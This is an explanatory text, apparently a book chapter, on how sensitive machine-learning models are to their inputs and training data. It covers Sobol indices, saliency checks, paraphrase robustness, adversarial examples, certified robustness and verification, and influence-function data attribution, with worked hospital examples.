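If each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, the network consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges. The derivative at a point gives the coefficients of the piece containing that point. In the readmission network, the piece that applies to a patient depends on which of the 9,000 units are active for that patient.

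A derivative can also miss an effect completely. Consider the function

f = x₁ + 3x₂x₃

where each input varies independently and evenly between −1 and 1. At the centre, where all three inputs are zero, the derivatives are 1, 0 and 0, so only x₁ seems to matter. But if x₂ is 1, raising x₃ by 0.1 raises f by 0.3, three times the effect of the same change in x₁.

Sobol indices avoid this by considering the whole range of inputs. They divide up the variance of f:

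first-order index of xᵢ = Var(average of f when xᵢ is known) / Var(f)

total index of xᵢ = 1 − Var(average of f when every input except xᵢ is known) / Var(f)

Each input has a variance of 1/3, so the term x₁ contributes 1/3 to the variance of f. The term 3x₂x₃ contributes 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, for a total of 4/3.

| Input | Derivative at the centre | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
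| x₁ | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| x₂ | 0 | 0% | 75% |
| x₃ | 0 | 0% | 75% |

The first-order index misses the interaction too, because x₂ has no effect on average when x₃ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The total indices add up to more than 100% because the interaction counts towards both inputs.

Software can compute all of a network's derivatives at one point with about as much computation as a few predictions, even with 2,000 inputs. Sobol indices take more computation. A common method runs the model N(d + 2) times for d inputs, with N often around 1,000, so it needs 11,000 runs for the nine readmission predictors and about two million for 2,000 record entries. To find out which inputs interact, the analyst would also have to examine 36 pairs in the first case and 1,999,000 in the second.

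Two million runs are feasible for a network of this size, but the method also assumes independent inputs, which is a harder problem. In hospital records, age, diagnoses and earlier admissions are related, so drawing them independently produces patients who could not exist, such as a newborn with ten earlier admissions. The index then partly measures how the network responds to such patients.

### Saliency maps and random weights

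Developers often show an image classifier's derivatives as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels have the most influence on the output. A doctor might use one to check whether a network's output depended on a tumour or on a surgical ink mark. Many methods alter the derivatives to make the maps clearer.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and drawing the map again. For the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map consists of the two weights, so new weights give a new map. If a method produces nearly the same map for a random network, the map can't show what the trained network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists two methods that failed, among others: Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values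 as it works back through the layers. A second test compares the maps of networks trained on correct and on shuffled labels.

Two replies limited the conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that left the derivatives unaltered responded to random weights, and that the result depended on how the researchers randomised them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps, including those from guided backpropagation, highlighted the correct object for trained networks and looked different for random ones. When a photograph contains a single object, the maps for trained and random networks may both outline it, which would make the original test hard to pass.

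The test is still worth running because it takes only minutes and can expose a useless map. But nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like, so a method that passes may still mislead. Even a map of the exact derivatives describes a function at only one point. At the centre of the function above, it would show x₂ and x₃ as irrelevant.

### Blurred pictures and reworded questions

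Testers can also make changes to the input that are likely to occur in use and count how many answers change. For images, they add blur, noise or compression to held-out pictures and measure accuracy again. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies, for example, lost most of their accuracy on heavily pixelated images, although nobody had designed the pixelation to mislead that network.

For language models, the corresponding changes are new wordings and formats. Early studies found large effects. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found differences of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, and Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work by Salinas and colleagues in which extra spaces or a polite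 phrase changed a model's predictions. Some of these differences may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) points out that simple scoring rules often fail when an answer does not have the expected format. For example, a model that writes "the second option" instead of "B" may be marked wrong.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this more carefully with 13 models and four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. They used a language model to write several paraphrases of each question, then discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. They turned off random word choice, so that only the wording could change the answer. The table shows some results for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

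| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions right in some wordings and wrong in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 90.8% | 85.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |

Average accuracy changes much less than individual answers do, because gains and losses cancel. If a new wording makes ten correct answers out of 100 wrong and corrects ten others, the score stays the same. A hospital that tests only one wording would not notice that many of the answers depend on it.

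Some of these conflicts probably come from faulty paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that both had exactly the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has five, 18% of questions have at least one faulty paraphrase. That is more than GPT-4.1's whole conflict rate, although a faulty paraphrase won't always change the answer. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. The drop in average accuracy could also partly reflect contamination, since GSM8K is public and models may have trained on the original wording.

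The results on SimpleQA's factual questions need a different caution, because the researchers counted "not attempted" as a third result. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 had conflicting results on 47% of the questions but was right only about 1% of the time, so most of its conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Randomness in a model's answers can also look like sensitivity to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models, notes that a judge may grade an identical prompt differently on repeated runs. If a judge approves a reply with probability 0.8 whatever the wording, two independent gradings differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. Testers can measure this rate by repeating each wording, then subtract it from the rate of disagreement between wordings. Turning off random word choice avoids the problem, but then a drop from 51% to 49%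 in the probability of the right answer is enough to make the answer wrong.

Other measurements from the past year gave mixed results. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 percentage points on reworded science questions for two older seven-billion-parameter models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test of choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. None of the four models tested changed its overall rate of choices by a statistically reliable amount on 262 reworded prompts. This is consistent with the results of Faghih and colleagues, because overall rates can stay the same while individual choices change. For agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) concludes from tests of 15 models that two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only small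 improvements in reliability, and that the more accurate models were still brittle when prompts were rephrased.

Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were more accurate and more consistent. Letting a model reason at length before answering improved both accuracy and consistency. They also had models paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, but often because they attempted more questions. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, and its wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%. A user could avoid this increase in wrong answers by asking the question in several wordings and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning.

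*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) relates these results to the local derivative. A language model converts words into numbers, so rewording the input moves it to a different point. The derivative times the size of the move predicts the change in output, but this prediction is reliable only for small moves, and replacing even one word may be too large a move.

### Worst-case changes

Natural changes are not chosen to cause mistakes. A worst-case change is the most harmful one within a given size. For a linear model, it is easy to find, because the score changes most when every input moves in the direction set by the sign of its weight. If each of n inputs changes by 1/255 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score changes by

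n × 0.01 / 255

A change of 1/255 is one step of brightness when pixel values run from 0 to 1. With 10 inputs, the score changes by 0.0004. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the score changes by 5.9, enough to move a probability from 50% to 99.7%. A person could hardly see the difference between the original photograph and the changed one.

Random changes of the same size have far less effect because they mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each input moves up or down at random, the change in the score has a standard deviation of √n × 0.01 / 255. For the photograph, that is 0.015, or 1/388 of the worst case. A tester who adds random noise to held-out pictures will therefore almost never find the harmful change.

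The formula contains the number of inputs but not the number of parameters, so a plain logistic regression on photographs has this weakness too. The nine-predictor readmission model is nearly unaffected by changes this small. Models with more inputs usually have smaller weights, but even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps the normal spread of scores about the same, the worst-case change still grows with √n. It is 123 times larger with 150,528 inputs than with 10.

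In a network, the local derivatives take the place of the weights. An attacker who has the weights can compute the derivatives, move each input slightly in the harmful direction, and repeat as the derivatives change. An attacker without the weights can try to estimate the direction from the model's answers. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) cite 2014 work by Szegedy and colleagues on such attacks, and note that a harmful change can also arise by accident. By the calculation above, accidental harmful changes of this size should be rare unless the score was already close to the cut-off.

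Developers can train a network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them. Even if an attack on the trained network fails, a better one might succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that the output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for a network of any size. Instead of classifying a picture once, the user adds random noise to many copies, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. The noise for each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network returns the most common answer with a probability of at least p, which must exceed 50%, the answer of this procedure stays the same for every picture within a distance of

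σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a normal distribution lies less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the input values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from supposing that a flat boundary separates the pictures that get this answer from all others. Noisy copies spread around the original with standard deviation σ in every direction. If a share p of them falls on the near side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away. As the original moves towards the boundary, the share falls, reaching 50% at the boundary. Provably, no other shape of boundary lets a shorter move bring the share down to 50%, so the distance is safe for every network.

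The user has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, and the certified distance is 1.37. Certifying a distance of 2 at this noise level takes about 95,000 copies that all get the same answer. The certificate covers only the procedure with the noise, so a hospital that used the network without noise would have no guarantee. Strong noise also makes classification less accurate.

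### Proof by propagating bounds

Verification can prove a property of the original network. The tool starts with a range for every input and calculates the range that each unit's output can have, layer by layer. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. A small network has two units and a score:

- a = x₁ + x₂, or zero if that is negative
- b = x₁ − x₂, or zero if that is negative
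- score = a − b − 0.1

The value of a ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, and b ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Combining the lowest a with the highest b gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the score, so the tool can't prove that the score is always positive. But that combination can't occur, because a is lowest when x₁ is 0.4 and b is highest when x₁ is 0.6.

Better tools keep track of such connections. One way is to use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre plus movements in several directions, each between −1 and 1. Writing x₁ as 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ as 0.2 + 0.1e₂ gives

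a − b − 0.1 = (0.7 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂) − (0.3 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂) − 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.2e₂

The e₁ terms cancel, and the score is always between 0.1 and 0.5.

This calculation is exact because both units stay positive throughout. If a unit may be zero or positive within the range, the tool has to use an approximation or examine the two cases separately. Twenty such units can give about a million combinations of cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Most tools for large networks therefore sometimes return an inconclusive result.

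### Results of the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verification tools on networks with 100 to 138 million parameters. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the problem by proving that the property holds for every allowed input or by finding a counterexample, an allowed input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

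| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Room objects, moving camera | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
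| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG16, was not the hardest to verify. Some of its problems allowed changes to only one pixel, which leaves most units nearly fixed. A network can also become harder to verify without any change in its predictions. The Relusplitter problems use rewritten networks that compute the same function as the originals but have more units that can be either zero or positive.

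The overall success rate of 94% doesn't apply to arbitrary networks. Participants voted on which sets of problems belonged in the main track, and proposers had filtered many of the sets to remove problems that were too easy. More informative figures come from six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. The table shows the four networks for CIFAR-10.

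| Allowed change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The guarantee lowers accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Bazinet and colleagues studied classified about 94% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. At 2/255, the wide network was more accurate than the standard one but had fewer certified pictures. It was harder to check, since the tool ran out of time on twice as many of its pictures, but it may be just as stable. If all the unfinished proofs had succeeded, 74.6% of pictures would have been certified for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one.

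Verification tools can also make mistakes. On a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which a team built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with no recorded errors. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Computers also round numbers, so a network's output near a boundary can differ between machines.

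No one can yet certify how a whole language model responds to changes in its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a tool that can only query a model would, in the worst case, have to check every possible text. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certificates for GPT-2, but they cover how single early layers distribute attention among the words of five samples, not the text the model produces.

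### Accurate networks that a nudge can break

Accurate networks are not always stable, which is one reason certificates matter. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a large family of constructed data distributions. For these distributions, there is a network that makes no mistakes on the training or test data but is unstable on nearly half of that data. Another network with the same layers is just as accurate but stable, and the two networks can have almost identical weights.

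A network can classify every training case correctly and still change its answer after a tiny change to the input. Suppose that all training cases of one class sit exactly at the corners of an n-dimensional cube, where n is the number of inputs, and that a network assigns this class only to points inside the cube or on its surface. It classifies all the corners correctly, but a small random move keeps a corner point inside only if every coordinate moves inwards, which has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. With ten inputs, 99.9% of small moves change the answer. A network with a slightly larger cube would be stable under small enough moves. Both networks make zero training errors, so this criterion doesn't determine which one is learned. Keeping the weights small doesn't rule out the unstable network, because multiplying its score by a tiny positive number leaves the sign, which determines the class,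 unchanged.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that computing and verifying stable, accurate networks can be "extremely challenging, if at all possible". That is too pessimistic for the cube, where a tester would find the problem at once by adding a little random noise to the test cases. The theorem also describes networks that are harder to catch, because they are stable on every case the developers have, and can be certified there, but are unstable on rare future cases. The number of cases needed to rule these out may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem concerns specially constructed data, so it does not show how often real networks have this defect. It also applies to networks with a single hidden layer, so depth is not the cause.

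### Which changes the certificates cover

The certified distances are often smaller than the changes that occur in use. The smoothing certificate covers distances only up to 1.16. Turning one black pixel white exceeds this limit, because it changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73. So does changing all 150,528 values by one brightness step, a distance of 1.52. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a much larger distance, although the photograph looks the same to a person.

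The camera problems in the competition are based on a change that happens in use, the movement of a robot's camera. But the example Ladner and colleagues give is a movement of 0.00001 metres, less than the width of a human hair. The proofs also treat each pixel as varying separately within the range it covers during the movement, so they include pictures that no camera could take, and a counterexample may be one of these.

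The sentence classification task has a similar problem. The proposers paraphrased each sentence, used a language model to convert the paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The winner found a wrongly classified point in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but such a point need not correspond to any sentence. Even when a box was proved free of such points, a new paraphrase could fall outside it. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces its inputs.

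Certificates are more useful when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The collision-warning networks take five numbers describing two aircraft, and the properties cover whole ranges of flight situations rather than tiny changes around a test case. In another task, networks with up to 800 inputs predict how long an aircraft component will last, and some of the properties require the prediction to move in the right direction when a measurement changes. The winner settled all 62 of these problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. A hospital might want a similar guarantee that a patient's forecast never falls as the number of earlier admissions rises. With the ten-parameter model, it only has to check that one coefficient is positive.

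## Sensitivity to individual training cases

A forecast depends on the model's training cases as well as the patient's own measurements. If deleting one training record would reverse a conclusion, users should know that before they rely on it. Refitting a regression without the record is a quick way to check, but retraining a network is slow and partly random, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the effect of deleting a record without retraining.

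### One patient who reverses the slope

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether home visits by a nurse keep patients out of hospital. It fits a straight line to the records of five patients and gets a slope of 0.68, so each extra visit is associated with 0.68 more days in hospital.

| Patient | Home visits | Days in hospital | Slope without this patient | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
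| B | 2 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| E | 10 | 10 | −1.00 | 17.25 |

The conclusion depends entirely on patient E. The other four patients lie exactly on the line "days = 6 − visits", so without E, each extra visit goes with one fewer day.

Cook's distance, which the statistician Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, measures how far all the predictions move when the analyst deletes one case:

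distance = sum of (prediction with the case − prediction without it)² / (p × s²)

Here p is the number of coefficients (2) and s² is the variance of the residuals (5.23). When E is deleted, the squared changes in the five predictions add up to 180.3. Dividing by ps², which is 10.45, gives E a distance of 17.25. A common rule of thumb is to examine any case with a distance above 1. Deleting patient D leaves the slope unchanged but moves the whole line up, so D has a distance of 0.23.

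The clinic now knows to read E's record before it cancels the visits. A large distance doesn't prove that the record is wrong, since E may be a very ill patient who needed both more visits and more hospital care.

### The few cases that matter most

Deleting cases one at a time can miss the influence of a group. If the clinic had a second patient identical to E, the slope would be 0.75, and deleting either patient would lower it only to 0.68. Trying every group soon becomes impractical. With 400 cases there are over a billion groups of four, so refitting without each one would take more than 33 years at one second per refit.

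Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a shortcut:

1. The analyst fits the model with a weight of 1 on every case.
2. For each case, the analyst calculates how fast the result would change if that case's weight changed slightly. This derivative is the case's influence score.
3. The analyst sorts the scores and picks the cases, up to 1% of the data for example, whose removal should do most to overturn the conclusion.
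4. The analyst removes those cases and refits the model.

The last step involves no approximation, so if the conclusion changes, the analyst has found a small group that overturns it. If the conclusion holds, some other group might still overturn it.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Oregon had allocated places by lottery, and the study used about 23,000 survey responses. It estimated that having Medicaid raised the share of people who rated their health as better than poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. Removing 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample, reversed the sign of the estimate, and removing 219 made the reversed effect statistically significant. Other results were much more stable. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican households, reversing the estimated effect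 on recipients' spending in the last period required removing 6.6% of the sample.

The most extreme example comes from a trial of small business loans in Mexico, where removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. This result needs caution because the original estimate was −4.5 with a standard error of 5.9, so its sign was already uncertain. Removing 15 households had a more surprising result, making the estimated effect positive and statistically significant.

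Standard errors don't measure sensitivity to removing a small share of the cases. They shrink as the sample grows, while the effect of removing a fixed share does not. If the influence scores are roughly normally distributed, removing the most influential 1% of cases moves the result by about 0.027σ, where σ/√n is the standard error. That is 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 cases and 27 with a million.

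The test is deliberately harsh, since no accident would remove exactly those 219 people. Broderick and colleagues treat a failure as a sign that the result may not carry over to a slightly different population, not as a reason to discard it. By that standard, many findings in biology would need a warning. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, compared gene activity in healthy and diseased cells. They could change the result for thousands of genes by removing less than 1% of the cells, and for hundreds by removing a single cell.

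### When the shortcut misses the group

Influence scores can miss the cases they are supposed to find. In linear regression, a case's influence score is its residual times a term for how unusual its inputs are. The exact effect of deleting the case is this score divided by (1 − leverage). Patient E has a leverage of 0.92 and pulls the line so close that E's residual is only 1.12. Based on the influence score, the predicted slope without E is 0.55, but the actual slope is −1. In this small example, E still has the highest score in the relevant direction, so refitting without E would expose the error.

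*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where refitting does not help. The data are 1,000 points with a slope of −1 and one added point a million units away on both axes, which changes the slope to nearly +1. The distant point's residual was so small that the method removed an ordinary point instead, and the slope stayed positive.

In another test, ten outliers together changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Adding up the effects of deleting each point separately did not reveal this change, even when each effect was exact. Statisticians call this problem masking. As with the two identical patients, deleting one outlier changes little while the others keep the fitted line in place.

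A greedy search passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. It deletes the most influential case, refits the model, recalculates the effect of each remaining case and repeats. It can fail on data constructed to defeat it, but the researchers found no realistic example. The extra refits take little computation for a regression, but a network would have to be retrained after every deletion.

### The influence function in four steps

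An influence function estimates how much the loss on one test case would change if one training case were removed. The argument below follows Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n cases. The gradient of this loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, is zero at the minimum.

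Second, removing training case z drops its term, which has weight 1/n, from the loss. At the old parameters, the remaining loss has a gradient of −(1/n) × g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, so those parameters are no longer at the minimum.

Third, the parameters move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature matrix H, also called the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient changes by about HΔ. Setting HΔ equal to (1/n) × g(z) gives

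Δ = (1/n) × H⁻¹ g(z)

Fourth, the loss on the test case changes by its own gradient times this movement:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the test prediction worse, so z was helpful.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter and predicts the same length of stay for everyone. If its loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average. Suppose 100 patients stayed an average of 5 days, and one of them stayed 25 days. That patient's gradient is 5 − 25 = −20, and the curvature is 1. By the formula, removing the patient lowers the prediction by 0.2 days; the exact figure is 0.202. For a new patient who stays 3 days, the gradient is 5 − 3 = 2, so the estimated drop in loss is 0.4, compared with an actual drop of 0.38.

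### Why networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Logistic regression normally meets both conditions, but networks usually meet neither. Developers often stop training early, so the gradient isn't zero. With more weights than training cases, the loss is flat in many directions, so H has no inverse, and the loss may curve downwards in other directions.

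The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with a similar matrix with no negative curvature and adds a small positive λ to the curvature in every direction. But the result can depend heavily on λ. Suppose removing a case leaves a gradient of 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 0.001. The formula gives a movement of 10 without damping, about 0.9 with λ = 0.01 and about 0.1 with λ = 0.1.

H is also too large to compute directly for a network with millions of weights. In 2017, Koh and Liang made influence functions practical for deep learning with methods that avoid writing out this matrix. Developers began to use the scores to find wrong labels and explain errors. Zhu and Cangelosi recount that Basu and colleagues in 2020 and Bae and colleagues in 2022 then found that the scores often disagreed with the results of retraining the network without the case.

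Bae and colleagues argued that the scores may still measure something useful. They often match a different quantity, roughly the effect of changing how much one case counts in training while keeping the network close to its current weights and predictions. That may help explain the existing network, but it does not show what would have happened without patient E, which is what the clinic wants to know.

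### Chance in retraining

Part of the disagreement comes from randomness in retraining. Suppose removing one patient raises the loss on a test case by an average of 0.01, while changing the random seed varies that loss with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one run with the patient and one without has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the effect. It would take about 200 such pairs, or 400 training runs, to reduce the standard error of the average difference to half the effect.

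No method can predict this random part from the data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides the squared error of any prediction into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes only from the randomness of training. It removes the second part by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that training always produces the same network from the same cases. The question then becomes how this particular network would have differed if some cases had been missing.

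### Differentiating through training

MAGIC answers that question without the curvature matrix, so it does not need training to reach a minimum. Training is a long series of small updates, each calculated from a batch of cases. MAGIC works as follows:

1. It starts with the finished network's loss on one test case.
2. It goes back through the updates in reverse order. At each one, it calculates how a small change in the network at that moment would have changed the final loss.
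3. For each case in the batch, it calculates how a change in the case's weight would have altered that update, and through it the final loss.
4. It adds up these effects over all updates.

The total for each case is an exact derivative with respect to that case's weight. To predict the effect of removing a group of cases, the user adds up their derivatives and extrapolates linearly from weight 1 (included) to weight 0 (removed).

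Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random sets of training cases, retraining, and comparing the predicted and actual losses using a rank correlation. This is 1 if the predicted and actual losses put the sets in the same order, and averages 0 by chance. With 1% of the cases removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight line is a good approximation only for small changes.

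Analyzing each test case takes three to five times as much computation as training the network once. This took 15 minutes on one graphics processor for one CIFAR-10 picture, but explaining 1,000 predictions would require as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that the derivative changes little when the weights on the cases change slightly, and many standard procedures are not. One workaround is to treat the network after its first few hundred updates as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of all earlier data.

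### Long training runs

The image network took only a few minutes to train, and the language models were only fine-tuned. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested the method on longer runs in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then checked whether the models could solve problems that combined operations in a new order.

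The method failed over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 updates. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step back, which compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵² over the whole run. The common 32-bit number format can only hold values up to about 10³⁸, so almost 45% of the scores overflowed. When Lee and colleagues limited the derivative's size, all the scores were finite, but their rank correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which chance could easily explain.

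MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues started from four saved versions and applied MAGIC to only the next 100 updates. The typical correlation was at least 0.99 in three stretches and 0.86 in the fourth, when the model was just starting to solve the problems. In one test of the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 updates. They had also changed the number of cases per update, so the length alone may not explain the drop.

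Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. Rankings of the same blocks of text were almost unrelated between runs with different seeds or settings, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A developer who deleted the blocks ranked most harmful and retrained with a new seed could therefore expect little benefit.

Whole categories of text gave more consistent results. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. To measure each category's overall value, Lee and colleagues removed one category at a time and continued training with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks instead. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126. The worked examples had the same format as the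 test, so they may have helped partly by teaching the format.

### Do the scores find the right text?

People who ask why a language model made a statement usually want to see the text it learned that from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence scores can find this text. They trained two models, one with and one without all the sentences they could detect that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which suggests that the removed sentences had taught the first model the answer. They checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed for the second model.

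The models were GPT-2-style, and the largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct statement than an incorrect version of it, such as "The boy hurt herself". The table compares BM25, a standard keyword search, with the best result from three ways of approximating the curvature.

| Removed material | Example | Share of top ten found by influence scores | Keyword search |
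|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with words of quantity | There are few cars | up to 86% | worse |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% | worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public texts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 26% | worse |

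The influence scores contain information, but a user who reads the top ten sentences will often miss the direct source. Keyword search found every reflexive pronoun because the word "himself" or "herself" identifies the pattern. It did poorly on facts partly because of how the researchers ranked sentences, and it did much better when they used only the correct statement. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, the influence scores worked well only when the correct version was compared with an incorrect one, which a user investigating a real answer may not have.

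Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, two-thirds of the ten sentences one method ranked highest named only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four points, so the models must have got many of them right from indirect evidence or by guessing, and these facts may have no single source.

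Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed and searched a sample of five million sentences, so a repeat could give different percentages. Nobody has run this test on a model the size of current commercial systems. Doing so would require training such a model twice.

### Certified rankings

In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) tried to prove that attributions are stable, meaning that one training case would still rank above another after any change to the training data up to a stated size. When they measured the size of a change by ordinary distance, they could not certify the ranking of any pair of training cases for an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Each score is calculated by dividing by how much the network's features vary, so a small change in a direction with little variation can alter the score enormously.

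They then used a distance that counts changes in those directions as larger, and certified 68.7% of the pairs. Part of the improvement therefore comes from redefining what counts as a small change. The certificates apply to a simplified version of the network that is linear around its trained weights. Retraining can lead to a different solution, which the proof does not cover. A certified ranking is stable but may still mispredict the effect of removing a case.

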